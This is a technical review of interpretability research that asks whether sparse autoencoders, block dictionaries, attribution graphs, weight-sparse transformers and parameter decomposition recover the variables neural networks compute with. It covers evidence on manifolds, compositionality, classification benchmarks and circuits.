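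Peng and colleagues suggest that both models may use one set of "platonic" atoms, which each model stores along its own directions. Their data also fit another explanation. The two SAEs learned from almost exactly the same texts, so a tariff unit could arise in both because tariffs are a distinct topic in those texts, one that any sensible grouping would pick up. Repeating the comparison with a much simpler representation, such as word counts, would show how many of the pairs depend on what the two models have learned.

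## Are the latent variables on-off features or continuous quantities?

Even a unit that many SAEs recover may not be a variable that the model computes with. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made a general version of this objection in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an online discussion. He suspects that networks compute with a modest number of continuous quantities, and that SAEs return the many separate cases those quantities can describe.

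### Giraffes and their attributes

Bushnaq imagined a network that draws whatever animal the user names. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers that describe the animal, such as its size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers turn these numbers into shapes. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find units for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the later layers compute with the fifty numbers, not with "giraffe". If someone set those numbers to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if no unicorn had appeared in training. Someone who had only the SAE's list of animal units would have no reason to expect this.

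His second example has two quantities, "tree" (how tree-like something is) and "size", which span a plane. A fir is high on both, a bush is small and moderately tree-like, and a house is large but hardly tree-like. Each lies in its own direction from the origin, so an SAE may return "fir", "bush" and "house" instead of the two axes. A larger SAE could also separate two kinds of bush that differ only in size.

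In both examples, the sparse variables differ from the composable ones. The fifty attributes combine freely, but all of them are active for every animal. The animal units are as sparse as possible, but representing a new animal requires adding a unit. Bushnaq wrote that "good summary variables are highly compositional, not sparse", and gave the temperature and volume of a gas as an example. Every gas has both, and you can't infer one from the other.

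The commenter nostalgebraist replied that language models differ from the animal network because they have many tasks and do roughly one at a time. A model completing a Latin sentence doesn't need to store an animal's height. Even if all fifty attributes are active whenever the task is drawing animals, they are rarely active across all text. A limited dictionary also favors attributes, because a hundred such tasks require 5,000 units at fifty attributes per task, but 100,000 units at a thousand separate cases per task. The sparsity rule favors separate cases, because each case needs one active unit instead of fifty. An SAE could therefore find the attributes, but whether it does depends on its size and on how many units it may activate.

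Another commenter, Sam Marks, described a partial test he ran with Aaron Mueller and David Bau. They trained SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-70M, after replacing its weights with random ones. If SAEs only picked up groupings already present in the text, their units should still have looked meaningful. Instead, most units fired on over 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token. What SAEs find therefore depends on what the network has learned. But the test doesn't answer Bushnaq's objection, since his animal network is also trained and would still produce a "giraffe" unit.

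### A network that uses both

A network might compute with animals in some places and attributes in others. Suppose a model has directions f₁ to f₁₀₀₀ for a thousand animals, all inside a space spanned by fifty attribute directions g₁ to g₅₀. One part of the model looks up facts about elephants, so it reads the "elephant" direction. Another part works out whether a furry animal will bother someone with allergies, so it reads the "furry" direction. Both are features, and we can write the activation vector a in terms of either kind:

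a = Σᵢ cᵢ fᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼ gⱼ

The sum over the 1,000 animal directions equals a, and so does the sum over the 50 attribute directions. If a dictionary contained all 1,050 directions and every unit had the value that the model reads, the total would therefore be 2a. Halving every activation corrects the total, but then no unit has the value that the model reads. Keeping only one kind of direction makes some parts of the model look needlessly complicated. With only animals, a part that reads size needs connections to a thousand units, and with only attributes, a part that looks up elephants needs connections to fifty.

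A complete list of a network's features is not necessarily a dictionary for its activations, even if every feature has a direction. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't settle this, because it excludes dictionaries that contain both wholes and their parts.

In this example, "elephant" is only shorthand for a bundle of attributes, because the model has no way to represent something as an elephant regardless of its size and colour. The model can still add "tiny" to "elephant" and recover both fairly well. Two unrelated directions in fifty dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√50, or 0.14, so they interfere only modestly. Because the example is constructed, it doesn't show how often trained models mix the two kinds of variable.

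### Would a full list of features explain a network?

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on feature directions and that each direction has one simple meaning, so a long enough list of directions and their meanings would describe the network completely. This is a much larger claim than that some features have directions, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

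Nobody has a clear test for what counts as a simple meaning. "Dog" may be one concept or a collection of breeds, and "greyhound" may be simpler or more complex than "dog". A larger dictionary can draw finer distinctions, up to one unit for every data point. Some variables may also have no meaning in terms of the input or output. For example, a network that repeats a procedure may keep a counter of the repetitions, which nobody would recognise from the texts on which it is active.

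A network can also act on knowledge that it doesn't store in any variable. A chess program may choose a move after searching through thousands of positions. The choice is stored in a variable at the end, but the reasons for it are spread across the search. Similarly, many small rules could make a network move its knights correctly without any feature that represents how knights move.

The doubts about simple meanings and counters mostly concern whether people can interpret the features. The chess example is more serious because it suggests that a complete list of features could still leave out part of the computation. These problems don't show that the features found so far are wrong. They matter most to someone who wants to show that a network has no hidden goal, since the absence of a "goal" feature would not prove that.

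Dividing inputs into cases can still help explain a network that doesn't compute with those cases. Software testers do this when they sort inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, then check a few from each group. If a network treats all red squares alike, a researcher can study the hundred kinds of object in the toy world instead of every possible picture. For facts that follow no rule, such as celebrities' birthdays, one entry per person may be the most compact description. The method works less well for new combinations, because a list of known animals doesn't predict what the network will do with a unicorn.

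### Days in a circle

Evidence that real models use continuous variables comes from quantities such as dates and temperatures. Engels and colleagues (2024) reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Smooth, low-dimensional shapes like this are usually called manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more manifolds in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences in which mainly one quantity varied, such as the temperature outside, and plotted the main principal components of the activations. The days formed a circle, the years a helix, and the colours a bowl-shaped surface.

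They then moved activations step by step from the centre of one value's cluster to the next. The model's answers changed gradually, for example from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", which shows that these parts of the activation space affect its output. But this is weaker evidence for a curve, because the later layers compute a continuous function and would respond gradually to small steps along any path.

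A circle shows why choosing the variables is difficult. A point on the circle has one degree of freedom, the angle θ, but writing it as (cos θ, sin θ) takes two directions. Most SAEs don't allow negative activations, so two perpendicular units reach only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin. Three units at 120 degrees to each other can reach all of it. If only one unit may be active at a time, each has to cover an arc, and with N evenly spaced units the largest error is sin(π/N) times the radius.

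| Description of a circle | Dictionary size | Description length | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates, positive or negative | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three units, never negative | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Arcs | 32 | 1 | 10% |
| Finer arcs | 315 | 1 | 1% |

An L1 penalty favours the arcs because their total activity on a circle of radius one never exceeds 1, while four units along the positive and negative axes average a total of 4/π, or about 1.27.

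Seven units can represent the seven days exactly, with one active at a time, but they don't encode the order of the week. If two coordinates place the days evenly around a circle, moving one day ahead is always a rotation by about 51 degrees. With separate units, the same step needs seven rules, one for each day.

### How SAEs cover a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which learned units can cover a curved set.

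- **Capture:** a small fixed group of units spans the subspace that contains the set, and the same group represents every point.
- **Shattering:** different units cover different regions and are rarely active together, like the arcs above.
- **Dilution:** the active groups overlap, and more units take part than the subspace has dimensions.

An ideal encoder provably captures a set lying in k dimensions if the reconstruction error is small, k of the units span those dimensions, and the cosine between any two units in the dictionary is less than 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, which lies in two dimensions, the limit is 1/3. The theorem assumes that training has already put the right k units in the dictionary, so it doesn't show that training will find them.

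The experiments used five kinds of SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 units. For each curved set, units were added one at a time, each chosen to explain the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of units exceeded the set's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. Many individual units responded mainly to one region, such as a single day of the week.

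To represent years, most SAEs had some units that fired for a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat these units as local pieces of a helix, but the units are also composable. Thirty units, ten for last digits and twenty for decades, can label every year in two centuries with two active at a time, and each digit unit means the same thing in every decade. A curved plot therefore doesn't prove that the curve's coordinates are the best variables.

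Curved sets may also explain some of the differences between the dictionaries that SAEs learn. Turning all 32 arcs by a few degrees gives a different dictionary with the same error, so two training runs can end up with different arcs. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions of different SAEs matched poorly, but their activations on the points of any one curved set were arranged in much the same way. However, SAEs that reconstruct the same points accurately must preserve their arrangement, so this similarity doesn't show that the SAEs learned the right variables.

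### A dictionary that never fills up

If an SAE covers a curved set with arcs, feature splitting can continue indefinitely. With N arcs, the average squared error on a circle of radius one is about π²/(3N²), so another arc always reduces it a little. Suppose the circle is active on a tenth of all inputs, and an unrelated on-off feature of strength one is active on one input in 100,000. Adding a unit for that feature reduces the average squared error over all inputs by 0.00001. Adding another arc reduces it by more than that until the circle has about 40 arcs. For the surface of a sphere, which is covered with small patches, the number is about 140.

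More generally, if the direction can vary in d independent ways, the squared error falls roughly as N^(−2/d). Suppose the frequency of the other features falls as the inverse square of their rank. If d is three or more, the curved set then takes a growing share of new units as the dictionary grows, approaching all of them, though slowly when d is three. A very large SAE could therefore contain far fewer distinct features than units. The calculation assumes that one unit at a time represents the curved set, so it doesn't apply to an SAE that captures the set with a small fixed group of units.

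### Subspaces as parts

An alternative is to keep the weighted sum but replace single directions with small subspaces. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary into blocks of b directions each. Its basic method represents an activation vector in three steps.

1. A linear encoder computes b coordinates for each block, which can be positive or negative.
2. The method measures the length of each block's list of coordinates, keeps the k blocks with the greatest length, and sets the others to zero.
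3. The decoder multiplies the remaining coordinates by their directions and adds up the results.

The sparsity rule limits how many blocks are active but not how many coordinates are nonzero inside an active block. This fits nostalgebraist's picture, in which each task is rare but has dense attributes. The blocks also remain composable, because a point on one circle can combine with any point on another. Methods that describe each input by a single subspace lose this composability. One of them, MFA, recovered 38% of the variance of the true parts in artificial data. After Fel and colleagues changed it to add its subspaces together, it recovered 88%.

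Three versions of the block method recovered 93–97% of the variance in data made by summing points from known curves, surfaces and lines, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53% on the same data. However, the data were built to suit the block method, and the score matches each curve, surface or line to only one block. For an SAE, each block is a single direction, which can capture at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle and a third of a sphere's, so an SAE could not score well.

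The test on a real image model, DINOv3, is fairer because it compares total bits, so any extra coordinates a method uses add to its total. The total covers the bits needed to identify the active blocks and to encode their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits on identifying what is active. Picking 16 out of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, picking the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits.

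When the directions inside each block had to be at right angles, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions for every dictionary size and sparsity tested. Without that constraint, the best size was between one and three, so the advantage over single directions was less clear. Fel and colleagues treat the general trend as reliable but not the exact optimum. Even with 16 dimensions allowed per block, a typical block effectively used only about three.

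Researchers had previously found neurons in the older image model InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular orientations. Separate neurons and SAE units each covered a narrow range of orientations, but a single 16-dimensional block was active for all of them. As the curve made one full turn, 59% of the variance in the block's response came from a component that cycled once, 18% from one that cycled twice, and 12% from one that cycled three times, so the response traced a more complicated loop than a circle. Each component needs two coordinates, so six directions account for 89% of the variance in how the block represents a single angle. Random noise of the same strength put only about 0.04% of the variance into each of the faster components.

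All these tests on real models used images. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be the wrong structure for language, where features can be hierarchical or change over time.

### Hierarchies, one unit at a time

Matching pursuit chooses units one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. It keeps single directions, and Bhalla and colleagues list it among the methods for learning hierarchies.

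Suppose the unit-length directions for "poodle" and "beagle" have a cosine of 0.6 and are both perpendicular to "dog". A text about a poodle has the vector 2·dog + poodle. Projecting it onto all three directions gives 2 for "dog", 1 for "poodle" and 0.6 for "beagle", although the text isn't about a beagle. Matching pursuit removes the "dog" component first and then the "poodle" component, which leaves nothing for "beagle". The broad feature and the narrow one each keep a separate latent variable, and a text about one breed doesn't activate the variable for a similar breed.

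But the procedure doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. If training has produced a merged unit in the direction 2·dog + poodle, matching pursuit will choose it first and stop. Choosing units in sequence can help once the directions are right, but the method's poor matches on SynthSAEBench give no reason to think it finds the right directions.

### Counting subspaces

When the parts are subspaces, or blocks, counting them is not enough to determine which set is minimal, because a single block that spans the whole space reproduces every activation exactly. Any useful measure must therefore count dimensions as well as blocks. The bit count that Fel and colleagues use does this, since every coordinate of an active block adds bits. Under this measure, which set is minimal also depends on the accuracy required, because a coarser description may need fewer dimensions.

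Uniqueness is also weaker for blocks, because the data can at best determine the subspace a block spans. The sparsity rule depends only on the norm of the block's coordinate vector, so the axes inside the block can rotate freely, as they can in methods based on variance. Identifying one set of axes as the true one requires further assumptions. Two SAEs that return different axes for the circle of days may therefore have found the same subspace.

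Deciding where one block ends and another begins is harder. Shai and colleagues trained a network on five random processes, and it kept each process in its own plane, with all five active on every token. Sparsity can't separate these processes, because five two-dimensional blocks and one ten-dimensional block both need ten coordinates, and neither description needs extra bits to identify the active blocks when every block is always active. We could separate the five planes by adding a rule that a block must not divide into subspaces whose coordinates vary independently. But the rule fails when the coordinates are Gaussian with equal variance, because they remain independent under any rotation. In that case, the data determine the block but not how to divide it.

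## Do the learned units simplify tasks or explain a network's computation?

If the parts of a representation match the latent variables, the answer to a question about the input should depend on only a few parts, and each step of the network's computation should combine only a few. This should hold whether the parts are single directions or small subspaces. We can test both predictions without a list of the true variables.

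### Classifying text with a few units

A learner that has the right variables should need few examples to find a rule that uses only a few of those variables. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B, then trained some classifiers on the model's activations at the last token and others on the SAE units active at that token.

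Each SAE classifier was a logistic regression, a linear rule that outputs a probability, fitted with an L1 penalty. Its inputs were the units whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 units from a dictionary of up to a million. The baselines, which used the raw activations, were ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

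With so many tasks, SAE units will do best on some by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a user who tries every method and keeps the one that scores highest on validation data. They measured whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved this user's results on fresh test data. For the last two rows of the table, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.

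| Condition | Training data | Effect of SAE units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 examples, balanced | Slightly worse on average |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% "yes" | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted texts | Test texts differ, for example in language | Often worse |

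The condition with few examples tests the theory's prediction most closely, and SAE units didn't help there either. This may be because the units mix the true variables, so that a rule with few variables needs many units. Classifiers with more units did do better. But some of the tasks may depend on many variables anyway. One task was to decide whether a newspaper had put a headline on its front page, and probably no short list of variables determines that. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even the model's true variables might give a classifier only a mild advantage. Their result is therefore better evidence about how useful SAE units are for classification than about whether sparse variables exist.

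In one of the failures, a single unit almost perfectly separated English sentences that mention a living room from those that don't. Its AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, was 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64 because the unit did not fire on the French phrase at all. A composable variable for living rooms would work in any language, so this unit represents something narrower than its description suggests.

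A single unit did better than trained classifiers in one unusual case. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of its labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, an SAE unit for ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than a classifier with 128 units, and much more often than logistic regression. An SAE learns its units without labels, so errors in the labels can't affect them. But the three methods were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the single unit did worse on the rest.

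Weak baselines can make SAE units look more useful than they are. An earlier report from Anthropic found that SAE classifiers had a slight advantage when they used each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, SAE classifiers beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of them. After they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, and the newer ones were not significantly better.

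### Concepts that nobody named in advance

Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to lower the priority of its SAE research. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results concern only tasks that start from a concept someone has already named, such as classification and steering (pushing a model to write about a chosen topic). For a named concept there are more direct methods, such as training a classifier on labelled examples or asking the model. SAEs have an advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for.

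Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a procedure that uses SAEs to generate hypotheses about, for example, what makes readers click on a headline. Researchers train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, select the units that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one. This produces hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". In earlier work by Movva and others, hypotheses from this procedure were statistically significant more often than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

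An unreliable unit does little harm here, because researchers can relabel the headlines using the unit's description and check whether the concept predicts clicks. This is a good reason to use SAEs for discovery, but it also makes successful discovery weak evidence that the units are reliable. A "protest" unit that misses half of all protests could still suggest a correct hypothesis, and so could a unit that mixes protests with strikes. The procedure also doesn't need a minimal set of units, because duplicates only produce the same hypothesis twice.

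### Adding an adjective to a noun

If the learned units are composable, a yellow shovel should activate the units for a shovel along with some for yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this with 200 nouns in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They placed each noun in the sentence "This is a ..." and added up to five compatible adjectives, one at a time, recording at each step which SAE units were active on the noun. If the adjectives only add information, the noun's original units should stay active.

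Typically, 20% to 60% of them did not. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The pattern was broadly the same in language models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A TopK SAE would fail this test by design, since any new active unit has to displace an old one, but most of the results come from SAEs without that limit.

SAEs can pass a similar test on artificial data. Bolik and colleagues made vectors from up to 100 known directions in 50 dimensions and compared the units active for a pair of directions with those active for each direction alone. The overlap was usually between 0.8 and 1.0, where 1 is perfect agreement, except in SAEs with too few units. So when the data are sums of directions, combining two directions can activate mostly the same units that they activate separately.

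According to Bolik and colleagues, overlap between directions seems too small to explain the loss. Absorption, in which a unit for yellow shovels could turn off the one for "shovel", also falls short as an explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption, lost units in much the same way as other designs. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost units had been active in an earlier layer. Most of these had fallen to near their threshold on the noun and were not strongly suppressed. The model may have used the information earlier and no longer needed it.

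The experiment also assumes that only the meaning of the phrase changes. In "This is a yellow shovel", the noun is one position later and no longer follows "a". A unit for nouns that directly follow an article should turn off, and this would count as a loss even though the unit is working correctly. Adding words that barely change the meaning, such as "certain", would show how much of the loss comes from changes in grammar and position.

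Bolik and colleagues also tested whether more typical members of a category share more active SAE units with it. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the test compares how many units "robin" and "penguin" each share with "bird". Across most categories, the number of shared units had almost no correlation with human typicality rankings. The units therefore don't reproduce human judgments of typicality, although a model might work well with variables that people don't use.

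### Interpretable units in untrained networks

*Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that units can have clear meanings even if a network has learned nothing. A transformer with random weights still gives each token its own vector, and its layers mix these vectors without erasing the differences between them. An SAE can therefore find a unit that fires on the word "Tuesday", and a description of that unit will predict its activity accurately.

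The few interesting units Sam Marks found in a randomised network were also of this single-token kind, so his test conflicts less with this result than it may seem to. An untrained network can do well on a score that counts such units as interpretable. Both tests therefore indicate that some interpretable units reflect the structure of the text, although they give different impressions of how common such units are.

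The control weakens a common argument that training leads networks to represent latent variables. A high share of interpretable units in a trained network supports that claim only to the extent that it exceeds the share in an untrained copy, or if the units represent something random layers could not compute. So a unit that fires on any sentence about deception is much better evidence than one that fires on the word "deception". Even then, the network might not use the unit, so we also need to know how units affect one another.

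### How to measure a link between units

The unit from the exclusive-or example, ReLU(red + square − 1), is active only for red squares. For a red square, both inputs are 1 and so is the output. The simplest way to measure the link from "red" is to delete it by setting "red" to zero. The output then falls from 1 to 0, so the link has a strength of 1. The link from "square" also has a strength of 1, so together the two links appear to account for twice the actual output.

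Integrated gradients, a method from 2017 that many later studies use, divides the credit so that the shares add up. It raises all the inputs together from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each one along the way. If fⱼ is the activation of unit j and Fᵢ is the function that computes unit i in the next layer, the strength of the link on one input is

Aᵢⱼ = fⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂Fᵢ/∂fⱼ)(αf) dα.

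In the example, the output doesn't change until both inputs reach ½. After that, the inputs contribute equally, so each gets a strength of ½, and the two strengths add up to the output of 1. Neither this number nor the one from deletion is the only correct strength for the link, because deletion tests whether the output needs an input, while integrated gradients divide credit for the output among all the inputs.

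A strong link on one input may be weak on others, so researchers average each link's strength over many inputs to get a graph of the whole network. They can then remove links, starting with the weakest, and count how many the network needs to keep working. To remove a link, they recompute the later unit as if the earlier unit were zero, while all other units still receive the earlier unit's real value.

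### Choosing directions for sparse links

SAEs look for directions that make activity sparse, but one can also look for directions that make the links sparse. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Local Interaction Basis*, working backwards from a network's last layer. In each layer, they found the principal components and rescaled them to equal variance. They then measured how sensitive the next layer was to each direction and rotated the axes to align with the directions that affected it most. They dropped directions that had almost no effect, even if those directions accounted for a lot of variance.

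This worked fairly well on small networks. In one that sorted small images into ten classes, 25 links between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread the distinction over several directions. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct answer raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network used it to tell the two groups apart.

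In five networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113), the new directions always needed fewer links than principal components across the attention layer, but across the feed-forward layer they did so in only three. On the language model GPT-2 small, the method gave little benefit. With either the new directions or principal components, removing 80–95% of the links caused a moderate loss of accuracy, but this would still leave about 29,000 to 118,000 links between two sets of 768 directions. Some directions tracked a token's position in the text, but the others had no clear meaning.

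Superposition could explain the difference. The method finds at most as many directions as a layer has dimensions, so it can't separate a larger number of variables. The small networks may have needed only a few variables, while a language model probably needs far more variables than it has dimensions. But the method might also have produced the wrong rotation, or had too little data to find the right one.

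### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, account for superposition. They use a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but takes the input of one layer and reproduces the output of that layer or a later one using a few active units. Researchers run a prompt through the model, note which units are active, and draw a link wherever one unit contributes to another. Each link is linear, so its strength is easy to calculate.

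Peng, Movva and colleagues describe two findings from these graphs. After a model wrote the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before it started the second line. It ended that line with "rabbit". Changing the activations supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme in advance. For the sum 36 + 59, one unit represented a final digit of 5 and another represented sums of roughly 40 plus 50. Together they led to 95, so two separate properties of the answer combined, as latent variables should.

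These examples show that sparse units can explain individual outputs, but explaining the whole network has proved harder. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that the graphs do not fully explain how attention heads choose which tokens to read from. The links are also noisy when averaged over all prompts, and are clean only when researchers calculate them separately for each prompt.

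The noise matters for composability because, if "red" keeps its meaning in every combination, its link to the red-square unit should have the same effect for every red square. Some of the noise may come from superposition, since two units whose directions overlap by chance appear linked even if they are never active on the same input. Measuring links on one prompt leaves out all the units that are inactive there, so the explanation of a single prompt can be short even if the explanation of the whole network is long and messy.

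### Networks trained with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers to have few connections from the start. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This applies the idea of compositional sparsity, because each neuron takes input from only a few others.

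The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task when all activations outside it were fixed at their averages. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine links.

1. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
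2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron from it.
3. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models, with few or no zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference comes from how Gao and colleagues measured size. They removed neurons and channels, then counted every nonzero weight between the ones that remained. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 nonzero weights between them, even if most are small, while a sparse model may have ten. Removing small weights individually could shrink the dense circuits too.

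A successful prediction is better evidence that Gao and colleagues understood the circuits. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, one model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method. The variable here is continuous, since the strength of one channel represents how deeply the list is nested.

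*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models could be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models.

Weight-sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models with similar capabilities. Setting more weights to zero while holding the total number fixed makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. On more complex tasks, the models still represent some concepts across several neurons that also serve other functions.

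These models show that a network can perform simple tasks with few links between meaningful variables. Ordinary training may not lead to the same variables, because nothing forces a dense network to use few links. As a first attempt to connect the two kinds of network, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators to and from a dense one. When they switched the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, it became much more likely to write the other mark. Editing a variable for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

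### Looking for parts in the weights

Parameter decomposition applies the search for a minimal set to the weights of an ordinary trained network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning behind it: if gradient descent writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The current methods write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts,

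W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Part c measures how much of the direction v_c its input contains and writes that amount along the direction u_c. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method allows superposition. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements.

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. On any input, one can remove the inactive parts in any combination without changing the network's output.
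3. Each part is as simple as possible.
4. Each input activates as few parts as possible.

The first two requirements together work against feature splitting. Suppose the network has one part, w, that handles all animals, and a method replaces it with one copy of w for birds and another for mammals. The two copies add up to 2w, so the method needs a third part, −w, to restore the original weights. On a text about a bird, only the bird copy should be active. The other two parts cancel, so removing both changes nothing. But removing only −w leaves 2w, and removing only the mammal copy leaves zero. The second requirement therefore rules out this split, whereas an SAE's loss has no comparable constraint.

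Testing every combination is impossible, so the methods differ in which ones they try. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes an earlier method that used gradients to estimate which parts mattered, kept only the top few, and checked the output. The paper's own method tries random combinations. Because random choices can miss a harmful combination, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for the most damaging one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

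Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It offered a better trade-off between the number of active parts and the accuracy of the output than transcoders did under standard training. The parts were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' units and showed less splitting. In the attention layers, many parts spanned several heads, which could explain why individual heads have been hard to interpret. The researchers also used their understanding of the parts to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emotions.

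These comparisons come from the method's developers, and the model is tiny. The method also assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs, so it would reveal little about a network like the one Shai and colleagues trained, which uses all its variables on every token. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues add that calling the parts a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

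Scaling up is difficult because the training signal has to pass through all the later layers. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reduces the work by looking only for the parts that handle a chosen set of inputs. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decompose one matrix at a time and require its parts to reproduce that matrix's own output. They also tie each part to an activation feature, so that the part is active exactly when the feature is. This let them work with models of up to eight billion parameters.

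Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. A language model was given four examples that activated one part and one example from a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 62% of the time for Cao and colleagues' parts and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, for parts from the method of Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues. The average overlap between the tokens that activated two different parts was also lower for Cao and colleagues' method, at 0.03 compared with 0.44.

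The method works at a larger scale, but it drops the two requirements that rule out the split into bird and mammal copies: that the parts add up to the original weights, and that one can remove inactive parts in any combination. Cao and colleagues left these out because including them had mixed or negative effects. The parts now turn on and off with a sparse code much like an SAE's, so, like SAE latents, they may split as the dictionary grows or change with the random seed.
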